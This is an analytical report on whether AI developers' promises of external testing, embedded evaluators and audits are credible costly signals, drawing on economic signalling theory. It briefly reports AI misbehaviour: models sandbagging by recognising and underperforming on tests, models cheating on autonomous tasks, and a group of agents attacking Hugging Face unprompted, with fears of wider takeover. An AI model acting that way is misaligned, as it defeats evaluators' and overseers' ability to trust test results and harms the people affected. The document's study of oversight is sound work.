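# Promises of outside testing by AI companies: costly signals or cheap talk?

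## What AI companies promise about outside testing

Outside testing is any assessment of an AI company's models or safety practices by people the company does not employ. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Since 2023 they have made several voluntary promises, alone and in groups, to let outsiders test their models before release or look at how they manage risk.

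Someone who hears an AI company promise outside testing cannot see how carefully the company works. They have only the promise, the company's reputation and whatever outsiders later publish. Economists have long studied the same problem in settings such as hiring and used-car sales, and their work on signalling and commitment can help assess how credible the promise is.

### What evaluators do

Evaluators are the organisations that carry out outside testing, and their results can affect major decisions. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address.

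Some tests measure what a model can do. An evaluator worried about biological weapons might write tasks that stand in for the hard steps of making one, give the model the tools a person would have, and count how often it succeeds. The developer can then compare the score with a danger threshold it set in advance. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because a model that fails may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives sandbagging as one reason safety scores are hard to trust.

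Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. This is called red-teaming. The testing company Gray Swan publishes red-teaming results for each new model. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in November 2026 single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also measures how often models cheat when working on ordinary tasks on their own. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

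Once a model is on sale, any customer can try tests like these. Before release, outsiders cannot buy access, so evaluators need the developer to grant it.

They depend on it even more when they review a developer's own risk report, which explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, so such a review may come after the decisions it bears on.

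### Who the evaluators are

METR is one of the older names among outside testers. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, listed METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon as outside groups that had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and complained that the wider research community could not corroborate the results. Governments also have evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

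The independence of these organisations is open to question. Anthropic's criteria rule out an evaluator that holds equity in the company it evaluates. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. It also says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for American public radio, describes doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science.

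### Testing a model and working inside the company

Under the older arrangement, an evaluator gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks, tests it and writes up the results. By then the developer has made most of the choices that shaped the model, and the launch may be close. The evaluator may also miss things it would have found with more time. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies should say before training starts which outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

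Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for months, with access close to an employee's. As Anthropic describes the role, they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the staff. This lets them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which nobody can do from a finished model alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei points to a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank to work alongside its employees. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to it.

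The practice is very new. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions, but it does have the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

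### The promises in order of date

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, on 21 July by the account of Crowell & Moring (2023), a law firm. Eight more companies joined in September, and the terms included internal and external testing before a product's release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
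- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls the first policy of its kind. Such a safety framework is a company's own written plan for the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them; by the Paris AI summit of February 2025 more than sixteen companies had committed to follow one.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed, in the wording that Belfield quotes, to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and to be open about how they did so unless openness would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
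- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, as summarised in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge the same day, and by the end of the month both Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to Huo.
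- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. They pledged "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to go through the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

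These dates show when companies made promises and are not evidence that anyone kept them. The wording has changed a good deal since 2023, when the companies promised tests of a product. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators access to the company itself, including its training processes. Their jobs would be to verify that it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned, that is, whether they pursue the aims their makers intended. Outsiders would be much more likely to notice if that promise lapsed than if a company assessed risks less often than was "appropriate".

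The accord is harder to classify. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the July 2023 commitments, did not. An external auditor who checks a company's controls may never test a model. President Trump described the agreement only as "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

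### Who is listening

Rival developers have the most immediate interest in whether a promise to wait for outside test results is credible. A developer that believes its competitor will wait can wait as well, because it has less reason to fear losing customers to a company that cuts corners. A developer that doubts this will treat the promise as advertising and carry on at the same speed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals, but public approval is easy to give and does not show whether a rival believes the promise.

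Officials deciding whether to legislate might leave testing to the companies if they believe the promises, or make it compulsory if they don't. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation for now, although the accord's text allows that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, which leaves the public unable to check what a participating company has agreed to.

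Business customers have to decide how far to trust a model. A hospital or bank that believed a developer's promise might let the model work with more sensitive records, or pay more for it than for a rival's. Serious outside testing lowers the chance of a disaster, a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal, but it may also delay products, so an investor who fully believed the promise could value the company higher or lower. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its September pledge, so the pledge's audience certainly included investors.

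In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Employees like these can choose where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic (Amodei, 2026). Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious stake in the story, and his recollection doesn't settle whether those companies adopted the practice or only the language. But it does describe a concrete way a company could lose recruits because of what they believe about its approach to safety.

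### Signals, promises and commitments

A signal is an action that lets others infer a fact they cannot observe. A job applicant who brings a folder of past work is signaling skill, which the employer cannot see directly but can infer from the work.

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, that nobody can check and that binds no one. The standard example is a used-car seller who says the car runs beautifully. Owners of good and bad cars both say this, so the buyer learns nothing from it, even though it may well be true.

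Suppose the seller offers to pay for all repairs in the first two years. This is a costly signal because the offer costs more for a seller with something to hide. An owner who knows the gearbox is sound expects to pay little, while one who knows it is failing expects a large bill and will probably not make the offer. Renting a smart showroom also costs money, but the rent is the same whatever the state of the cars, so the showroom should not impress the buyer much unless honest sellers have some further reason to want it.

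In economics, a commitment is a step that limits what a person can do later, or means they will lose something if they back out. Someone who wants to give up smoking might hand a friend £500 and get it back only if they have not smoked by the summer. AI companies use the word more loosely. Their "voluntary commitments" of 2023 were promises, and whether any of them was a commitment in the economic sense depends on what a company would have lost by breaking it.

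A promise is verifiable if it is worded and monitored so that outsiders can tell whether it was kept. A landlord can check a bank statement to see whether a tenant kept a promise to pay the rent by the first of the month, but a promise to "look after the flat" is mostly unverifiable. A verifiable promise can still be trivial, as when a company promises to publish a document but can put anything in it.

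Suppose a careful AI developer and a careless one both announce that they welcome outside testing. Testing is more likely to turn up a serious problem at the careless one, but outsiders can't tell directly which is which. If both could make this announcement equally easily, it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart, just as a seller's claim that a car runs well doesn't help a buyer if sellers of bad cars say the same. The testing itself might still be useful, because evaluators can find faults in a model whatever the company's reasons for inviting them in.

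## When a promise tells the listener anything

Suppose a listener, such as a regulator or a large customer, hears a developer promise outside testing and thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Convincing the listener that it is careful would be worth 20 to the developer, and half-convincing the listener would be worth 10. A developer that makes no promise gets 0. Testing costs 2 in fees and staff time, and delaying a release to fix a problem costs 50. Testing finds a problem that calls for a delay 10% of the time at a careful developer and 60% of the time at a careless one.

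These numbers are invented, and only evidence can show how much real costs differ between careful and careless companies. The numbers are useful because the main results in signalling theory mostly depend on whether some expected cost, meaning the average over many releases, exceeds the developer's gain.

### When words cost nothing

If a developer only announces that it welcomes outside testing, the announcement is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such talk can be worth listening to, because a speaker who would suffer from misleading the listener has a reason to tell the truth. They disagree with some economists, who conclude that nobody should pay attention to cheap talk.

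In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows her own ability. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the easy one, which would bore her, is worth 0. If she is less able, the demanding job is worth 0 and the easy one 1. Rayco also does best when the job fits, so Sally can tell Rayco how able she is and Rayco can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so that the job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. She will claim to be able in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

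Many real cases fall in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender who wants to exaggerate somewhat can still pass on rough information. Say Sally's ability lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she wants Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Rayco can't trust an exact claim, because she would inflate it. But she can credibly choose between two vague reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", from which Rayco would estimate her ability at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. If her true ability is 0.2, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.3. The estimate of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so she reports "below 0.3". At exactly 0.3 she would be indifferent between the two reports, which is why the line falls there. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no such line would exist and Rayco would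 have to ignore her. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

The developer's announcement is like Sally's claim when everyone wants the better-paid job, so the listener's 50% stays at 50%.

Promises raise a further problem because they concern what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin ask whether the speaker would still want to keep the promise once the listener believed it. If two friends want to eat together and one says she is going to a particular restaurant, she will want to go there because she expects to meet the other. A developer that makes a bare promise to delay a flawed model has no such incentive, because if testing finds a problem after the listener has been persuaded, the delay costs the developer 50 and gains it nothing more.

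Words alone can still be enough in some dealings between a developer and an evaluator. A developer that really wants an evaluator to find the faults in its new model has no reason to lie about which parts worry it. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than they should according to game theory, so some listeners will probably believe announcements that, in theory, they should ignore.

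### Costs that fall harder on the careless

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn something useful from applicants who all have a reason to praise themselves. In his example, half the applicants might produce 1 for the employer and the other half 2. Education adds nothing to what they produce, but an amount y of it costs the more productive group y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else.

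A less productive applicant will not get the education if it costs more than the extra 1 in pay, so the required level must be above 1. Education costs a more productive applicant half as much, so that applicant will still get it if the required level is below 2. Anywhere between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the groups apart by their education alone. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Spence's condition is that the signal must cost more for the people the employer would rather not hire.

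Binding delay meets this condition in the example. Under binding delay, a rule fixed in advance keeps a model unreleased until the developer has dealt with what testing found. Both developers pay 2 for the test. The careful one also has a 10% chance of a further cost of 50, so its expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7. The careless one has a 60% chance of that further cost, so its expected cost is 2 + 0.6 × 50 = 32. Either developer would gain 20 by promising, so the careful one would come out 13 ahead and the careless one would lose 12. Only the careful one promises, so the listener can be sure which type it is dealing with.

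If there is instead no delay and developers can keep the results private, testing costs each developer 2 and has no other consequences. Both promise testing, because even a listener who remains at 50% is worth 10 to them, while staying silent is worth 0. Spence described the same outcome in hiring, where everyone meets a job requirement because failing to meet it would look bad, so the employer learns nothing from it.

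A difference in cost between the types isn't enough either. Spence imagined a case in which people could buy only one or three units of education. One unit would cost too little to keep the less productive out, and three would cost too much for anyone. A delay can likewise cost too little to separate the types or too much for any company to accept.

| Cost of a delay | Expected cost to the careful developer | Expected cost to the careless developer | Who promises |
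|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8 | Both |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | Only the careful one |
| 250 | 27 | 152 | Neither |

For the promise to separate the two types completely, a delay has to cost between 30 and 180. Within that range, a more expensive delay raises the careful developer's expected cost without making the promise more informative. At 150, that expected cost would be 17 instead of 7. Spence found similar waste in his example, where, with equal numbers in each group, even the productive applicants could end up worse off than if nobody could signal. Unlike education in his example, though, a delay is useful in itself because it keeps a flawed model off the market while the developer works on it.

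Spence also pointed out that a signal can stop working if it is too useful in its own right, because then everyone will want it. If testing saved the careless developer more than 12 by catching expensive faults early, that developer would promise too. This would be good for safety, but the listener could no longer use the promise to tell the companies apart.

### When the developer can break its word

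So far in the example, developers have not been able to back out of the promise. Now suppose a developer can, but loses a total of R if it does. R includes penalties under a contract, the loss of staff who leave, and whatever the developer loses when listeners stop thinking it is careful.

If R is less than the 50 that a delay costs, a developer whose test finds a problem will break its promise and release the model. The careless developer can expect to do this 60% of the time, so promising costs it 2 + 0.6R on average. The promise stops being worth making only when that cost exceeds 20, which requires R to be more than 30.

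Losing its reputation would not be enough to deter a careless developer, because that reputation was worth only 20. With R at 20, the developer's expected loss is 14, so it still comes out 6 ahead. Deterring it would take an additional penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a large customer with the right to cancel.

A promise can still be partly informative when the loss, R, is somewhat below 30. If R is 25, the careless developer gives up 17 by promising. In the stable outcome, the careless developer promises a little under one time in five, and a listener who hears a promise can be 85% confident that the developer is careful. That confidence is worth exactly 17 to the developer, so a careless one gains nothing by promising more often. If R is below about 13, the careless developer always promises and the listener learns nothing.

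A promise can reveal that a developer is careful even if the developer won't keep it. At an R of 40, the careless developer doesn't make the promise, because its expected cost would be 26. The careful developer does, but if testing finds a problem, breaking the promise costs 40 and waiting costs 50, so it releases the model anyway. The listener would be right to infer that the company is careful but wrong to rely on the delay. The careful developer keeps its promise only if R is above 50.

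Economists and political scientists call this kind of arrangement tying one's hands. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea for the Cold War, when the United States, as Reiter recounts, needed other countries to believe that it would fight to defend its global interests. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared two ways leaders might convince other states of their intentions. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat, so that backing down would hurt them politically at home. Or they can sink costs by spending money they can't get back whatever they do next, for example on moving troops.

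The testing fee of 2 is a sunk cost, and in the example no such fee, however large, could separate the developers. Both pay the same fee and stand to gain 20, so a high enough fee would deter both. A sunk cost could separate them if the careful developer had more to gain. Suppose a good reputation were worth 40 to the careful developer, which expects to benefit from it for years, and only 20 to the careless one, which expects an accident before long. Charging both a fee of 25 would then deter only the careless developer.

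In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to operate in every real case. Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, cited in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), found little evidence that the domestic penalty for backing down was crucial in any of them.

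Quek argued that Fearon's list was incomplete. A sender can incur a cost when it makes a promise or afterwards, and the cost may or may not depend on whether it follows through, which gives four kinds of cost. A fee that a developer has already paid an evaluator is a sunk cost. Agreeing to pay for embedded evaluators over several years creates what Quek calls an installment cost, but if the developer can stop paying, it needs a further penalty to make the commitment credible. A deposit that the developer gets back if it waits for the results would be a reducible cost. A contractual penalty for releasing a model too early would tie the developer's hands.

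Quek then ran online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to test how credible people find each of them. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What following through changes | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
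|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | Nothing | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible | At the start | Sender recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Installment | Later | Nothing | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Sender avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A small cost was no more convincing than no cost, unless the sender could recover it by following through. A high cost raised the ratings for sunk, reducible and tied-hands signals. For installment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance. If people judge AI companies the same way, a modest testing budget spread over several years might add little to a developer's credibility, but a deposit could add a lot.

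That inference calls for caution. The four descriptions of a costless threat got average ratings from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is nearly three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost, so the wording evidently mattered a great deal, and comparisons between the rows are unreliable. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they were judging a threat of war rather than a company's promise. However, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve, so the effect isn't limited to people answering surveys online. But these experiments measure what observers believe, so they can't show that the observers were right to believe it.

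The loss needed to make a promise credible also grows with what the developer could gain by cheating. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Quek's four costs to whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They argue that a penalty which looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and more powerful. Likewise, if convincing the listener in the example were worth 30 to the developer instead of 20, R would have to exceed about 47 to keep the careless developer from promising. If it were worth more than 32, no penalty would be large enough, because the careless developer could promise, accept the delays and still be better off.

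### Publishing the results

A published bad finding can serve the same purpose as R. Suppose the developer does not promise to delay but agrees to let the evaluator publish whatever it finds. Suppose also that a bad finding would cost the developer an amount L in cancelled contracts, lawsuits or closer attention from regulators. Promising then costs the careful developer 2 + 0.1L and the careless one 2 + 0.6L. As before, the careless developer does not promise once L is more than 30. The careful one still promises until L reaches 180.

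Damage to the developer's reputation for care can't alone account for a loss that large, because that reputation is worth 20 at most. Also, if listeners are convinced that only careful developers make the promise, they will attribute a bad finding to bad luck, since one in ten careful developers gets one. At least part of the loss must therefore come from people who react to the fault itself, whatever they think of the company. A hospital might cancel its contract because the model gives dangerous advice, even if it still considers the developer careful.

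If the penalty for bad findings is too small to deter the careless developer, both developers will promise testing and the promise won't help the listener tell them apart. The test results still will, provided someone publishes them. Careful developers get clean results 90% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time, so a clean report raises the listener's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 69%, and a bad report lowers it to 14%.

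Developers often decide for themselves what to publish. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a reason to think this may not matter. Suppose a seller has a closed box containing anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about how many there are but can't lie, because the buyer will count them later. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least three", the buyer should assume there are exactly three, because a seller with four would have said four. The seller can foresee this and might as well give the true number.

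Milgrom (1981) reached a similar conclusion about salesmen in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, buyers assume that any information a salesman holds back is unfavourable to the product. If the same reasoning applies to AI, developers with the best test results would publish them, which would make the silent ones look worse on average. The best of the silent developers would then have a reason to publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst results had nothing to gain by publishing.

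The argument needs several conditions, and outside testing may fail to meet any of them:

- Listeners have to know that the developer has results. Suppose evaluators have tested only half of all developers and nobody outside knows which half. A silent developer might have a bad result or might never have had a test. In the example, the listener's confidence in a silent developer would then be 41%, compared with 14% if everyone knew that a test had taken place.
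- Someone has to be able to check the claim cheaply. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. A claim that a model's safeguards are "robust" is closer to the boast.
- Explaining the result must cost little. Grossman's doctor might need to give a patient several years of medical training to explain a contribution to research on ulcers, and some technical findings about AI models are probably as hard to convey to a customer.
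- The developer must have no respectable reason for keeping quiet. Companies may withhold results to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping someone build a weapon, so outsiders can't treat every redaction as an admission.
- Lying has to be impossible or very expensive. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, looked at senders who can lie at a price. They exaggerate, and the best of them end up making the same claims as some who are not as good.

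Under the first of these conditions, even a promise that any company could make without giving anything up can be useful. Suppose a developer says publicly that a named evaluator will test its next model by March, and the evaluator confirms that it did. The developer can't later let people assume that there was no test, so if it says nothing about the test in April, people can infer much more from its silence than they could have without the promise.

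Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or check. For these, a warranty against breakdowns, like the used-car seller's offer to pay for repairs, can substitute for a statement about quality, and buyers have reason to suspect a seller who offers less than a full one. A binding delay is similar because outsiders can't observe how careful a developer is, but they may be able to observe that an evaluator reported a serious problem and that the release date moved.

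### Reputation in repeated dealings

Spence was writing about job applicants, who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. He noted that the cost of education makes their signals credible, as reputation does for people more prominent in their markets. AI developers release models repeatedly, so reputation might help make their promises of outside testing credible.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard argument. As *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises it, sellers keep quality high to protect future profits, which requires prices to stay above the cost of making an extra unit. In the example, the careful developer gains 13 from each release on which listeners trust it, after allowing for tests and delays. It loses 50 by waiting to fix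 a problem, slightly less than it gains from trust over four releases. If it expects at least four more releases and would lose all trust by breaking its word, it will wait, even if no contract or law requires it to. A company that thinks its next model will decide who wins the market has much less future gain from trust to lose.

The careless developer can exploit this. It would lose money by keeping the promise every time, but it can promise, pay for the tests, and break its word the first time one of them finds a problem. It gains 18 from each release until then, and the first problem comes on average after fewer than two releases, so it ends up with about 30. According to the survey of earlier work in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), economists have known since 1982 that uncertainty about someone's type can encourage them to imitate a better type for a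 while.

This suggests that listeners should give little credit for a first promise and more as a record builds up. Three published clean tests in a row would raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 92%, because a careless developer would produce such a record only about 6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If an evaluator misses the same problems every time, the second and third results add much less.

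Reputation also depends on outsiders being able to tell misconduct from bad luck. Arghal and colleagues model an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is before the user decides whether to hand over a task. They prove that complete honesty can't be a stable outcome in their model. If the user expects honesty, a failure after a confident report looks like an honest mistake, so the agent can exaggerate without harming its reputation. A developer whose model causes harm after passing its tests could also claim an honest mistake, and outsiders who had seen only a summary of the tests would have trouble judging that claim.

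### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that evaluators find problems at fixed and well-known rates. A test that found problems half as often at both developers would cut the expected cost of a binding delay to 4.5 for the careful one and 17 for the careless one. The careless developer would then find it worthwhile to promise. Developers that choose their evaluators therefore have some control over how informative their promises are. A model that hides its abilities during testing would weaken the signal in the same way.

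False alarms cause the opposite trouble. If a third of the tests that should have come back clean wrongly showed a problem, the careful developer would face a delay 40% of the time. Its expected cost would be 22, more than it stands to gain, so neither developer would promise. An outsider who saw a company refuse to bind itself to delay if a test found a problem couldn't tell whether the company had something to hide or merely distrusted the test.

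Developers may not know their own type either. A careless developer that believes it is careful expects the promise to cost 7, so it promises. One that thinks it is equally likely to be careful or careless expects a cost of 19.5 and would also promise, but only barely. In both cases the listener learns how confident the company is, which may have little to do with how careful it is. This seems a serious limitation for AI, where the people building a model are often unsure what it can do until someone tests it.

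Types can also change. Patell and Guest point out that the usual models hold a state's intentions fixed, although its leaders can be replaced or change their minds. A developer that was careful when it made a promise may have new executives or investors, or much less money, by the time a test finds something. Its rivals' behavior matters too, because a delay that costs 50 when they are also waiting could cost far more when they are not.

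## The case that these promises are costly signals

A developer's rivals affect how much it gives up by making promises, and Dario Amodei argues that those promises can also change how the rivals behave. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety work to keep up with each other. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that it can build AI carefully and still make money, and the others then have to compete with it on safety. Amodei says in his September 2026 essay that Anthropic has tried to start such a race since its founding.

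### What Amodei pledged

Amodei gave two reasons for going further now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed "pacing", which means improving models slowly enough for companies to make them safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it.

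Anthropic's own publications can't provide that confirmation. Its model cards and risk reports, which describe its models' dangers and safeguards, run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this remark as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Long reports may also be getting easier to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, starts from the observation that generative AI makes it far easier to produce the signals people use to judge one another's ability. A careless developer with a good model could presumably produce a long and polished risk report.

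Amodei's pledge takes some of that choice away from the company. Nolan reported that evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently. They could see whatever the company's own risk assessors see, and Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to make those competitors match it.

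Anthropic could instead have promised to publish everything. In October, it said that some of its safety information could help attackers and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions and some of the evidence, although under terms they later accepted, Anthropic can redact anything not already public.

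Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had made much the same case in January in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They proposed four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the whole organisation. Embedded evaluators would bring Anthropic closer to this second level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for METR or Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are also in a good position to know what auditors can't see.

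### From one company's costs to its rivals' behaviour

The race to the top starts with a cost that outsiders can see. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion or more in evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year. A careless company with enough money could spend that too. Giving outside testers access is harder to copy, because a company with more to hide takes a bigger risk by letting in people who can investigate and publish what they find.

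Permanent access makes this difference larger. If a bad finding in the earlier example means a loss of only 10, a single test has an expected loss of 3 for the careful developer and 8 for the careless one, so both promise it. If the evaluators stay and run four such tests, the expected losses rise to 12 and 32. Convincing the listener is still worth 20 in total, so only the careful developer gains by promising.

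Listeners also have to reward the company that bears the cost. Amodei relies mainly on recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares these "market-like forces" to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they work through many uncoordinated decisions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also treats companies, workers, governments and universities as a single system in which signals spread and alter behaviour. It criticises proposals for companies to voluntarily make their technology better for society, because such proposals tend to ignore what would motivate a company to do so. In Amodei's account, the motivation is better recruits and more customers.

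Buyers and governments could increase that reward. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and that governments clarify whether insurers cover AI risks. A careful developer could then gain contracts as well as a better reputation from an audit.

Finally, rivals copy the practice so that they don't lose people or business. Amodei thinks the leading company can influence rivals the most, though others can have some influence. He admits that this creates a tension, because staying ahead also speeds up the field. Within two days of his September call to slow down, rival chief executives had backed it, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI was soon expanding its own work with outside evaluators.

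Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but sees a flaw in it. People who want a job at Anthropic need to fit in there, so they may praise a safety practice they don't care much about. The company they turn down may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though that might still lead it to adopt the practice. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic's own standards are far too low. If so, Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a faster race to build powerful AI without offering them a good enough safety standard in exchange.

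If every developer took in permanent evaluators on the same terms, the promise would no longer show which ones were careful, and outsiders would have to judge them by what the evaluators published. Amodei would presumably count that outcome as a success, since he wants the whole industry to become safer.

### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner looked for costly signals among AI companies in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper they wrote in October 2023 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. They classified a public commitment to test AI models as a signal that ties the sender's hands, and a large investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. One of their three case studies compared OpenAI,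 whose board Toner sat on at the time, with its competitor Anthropic.

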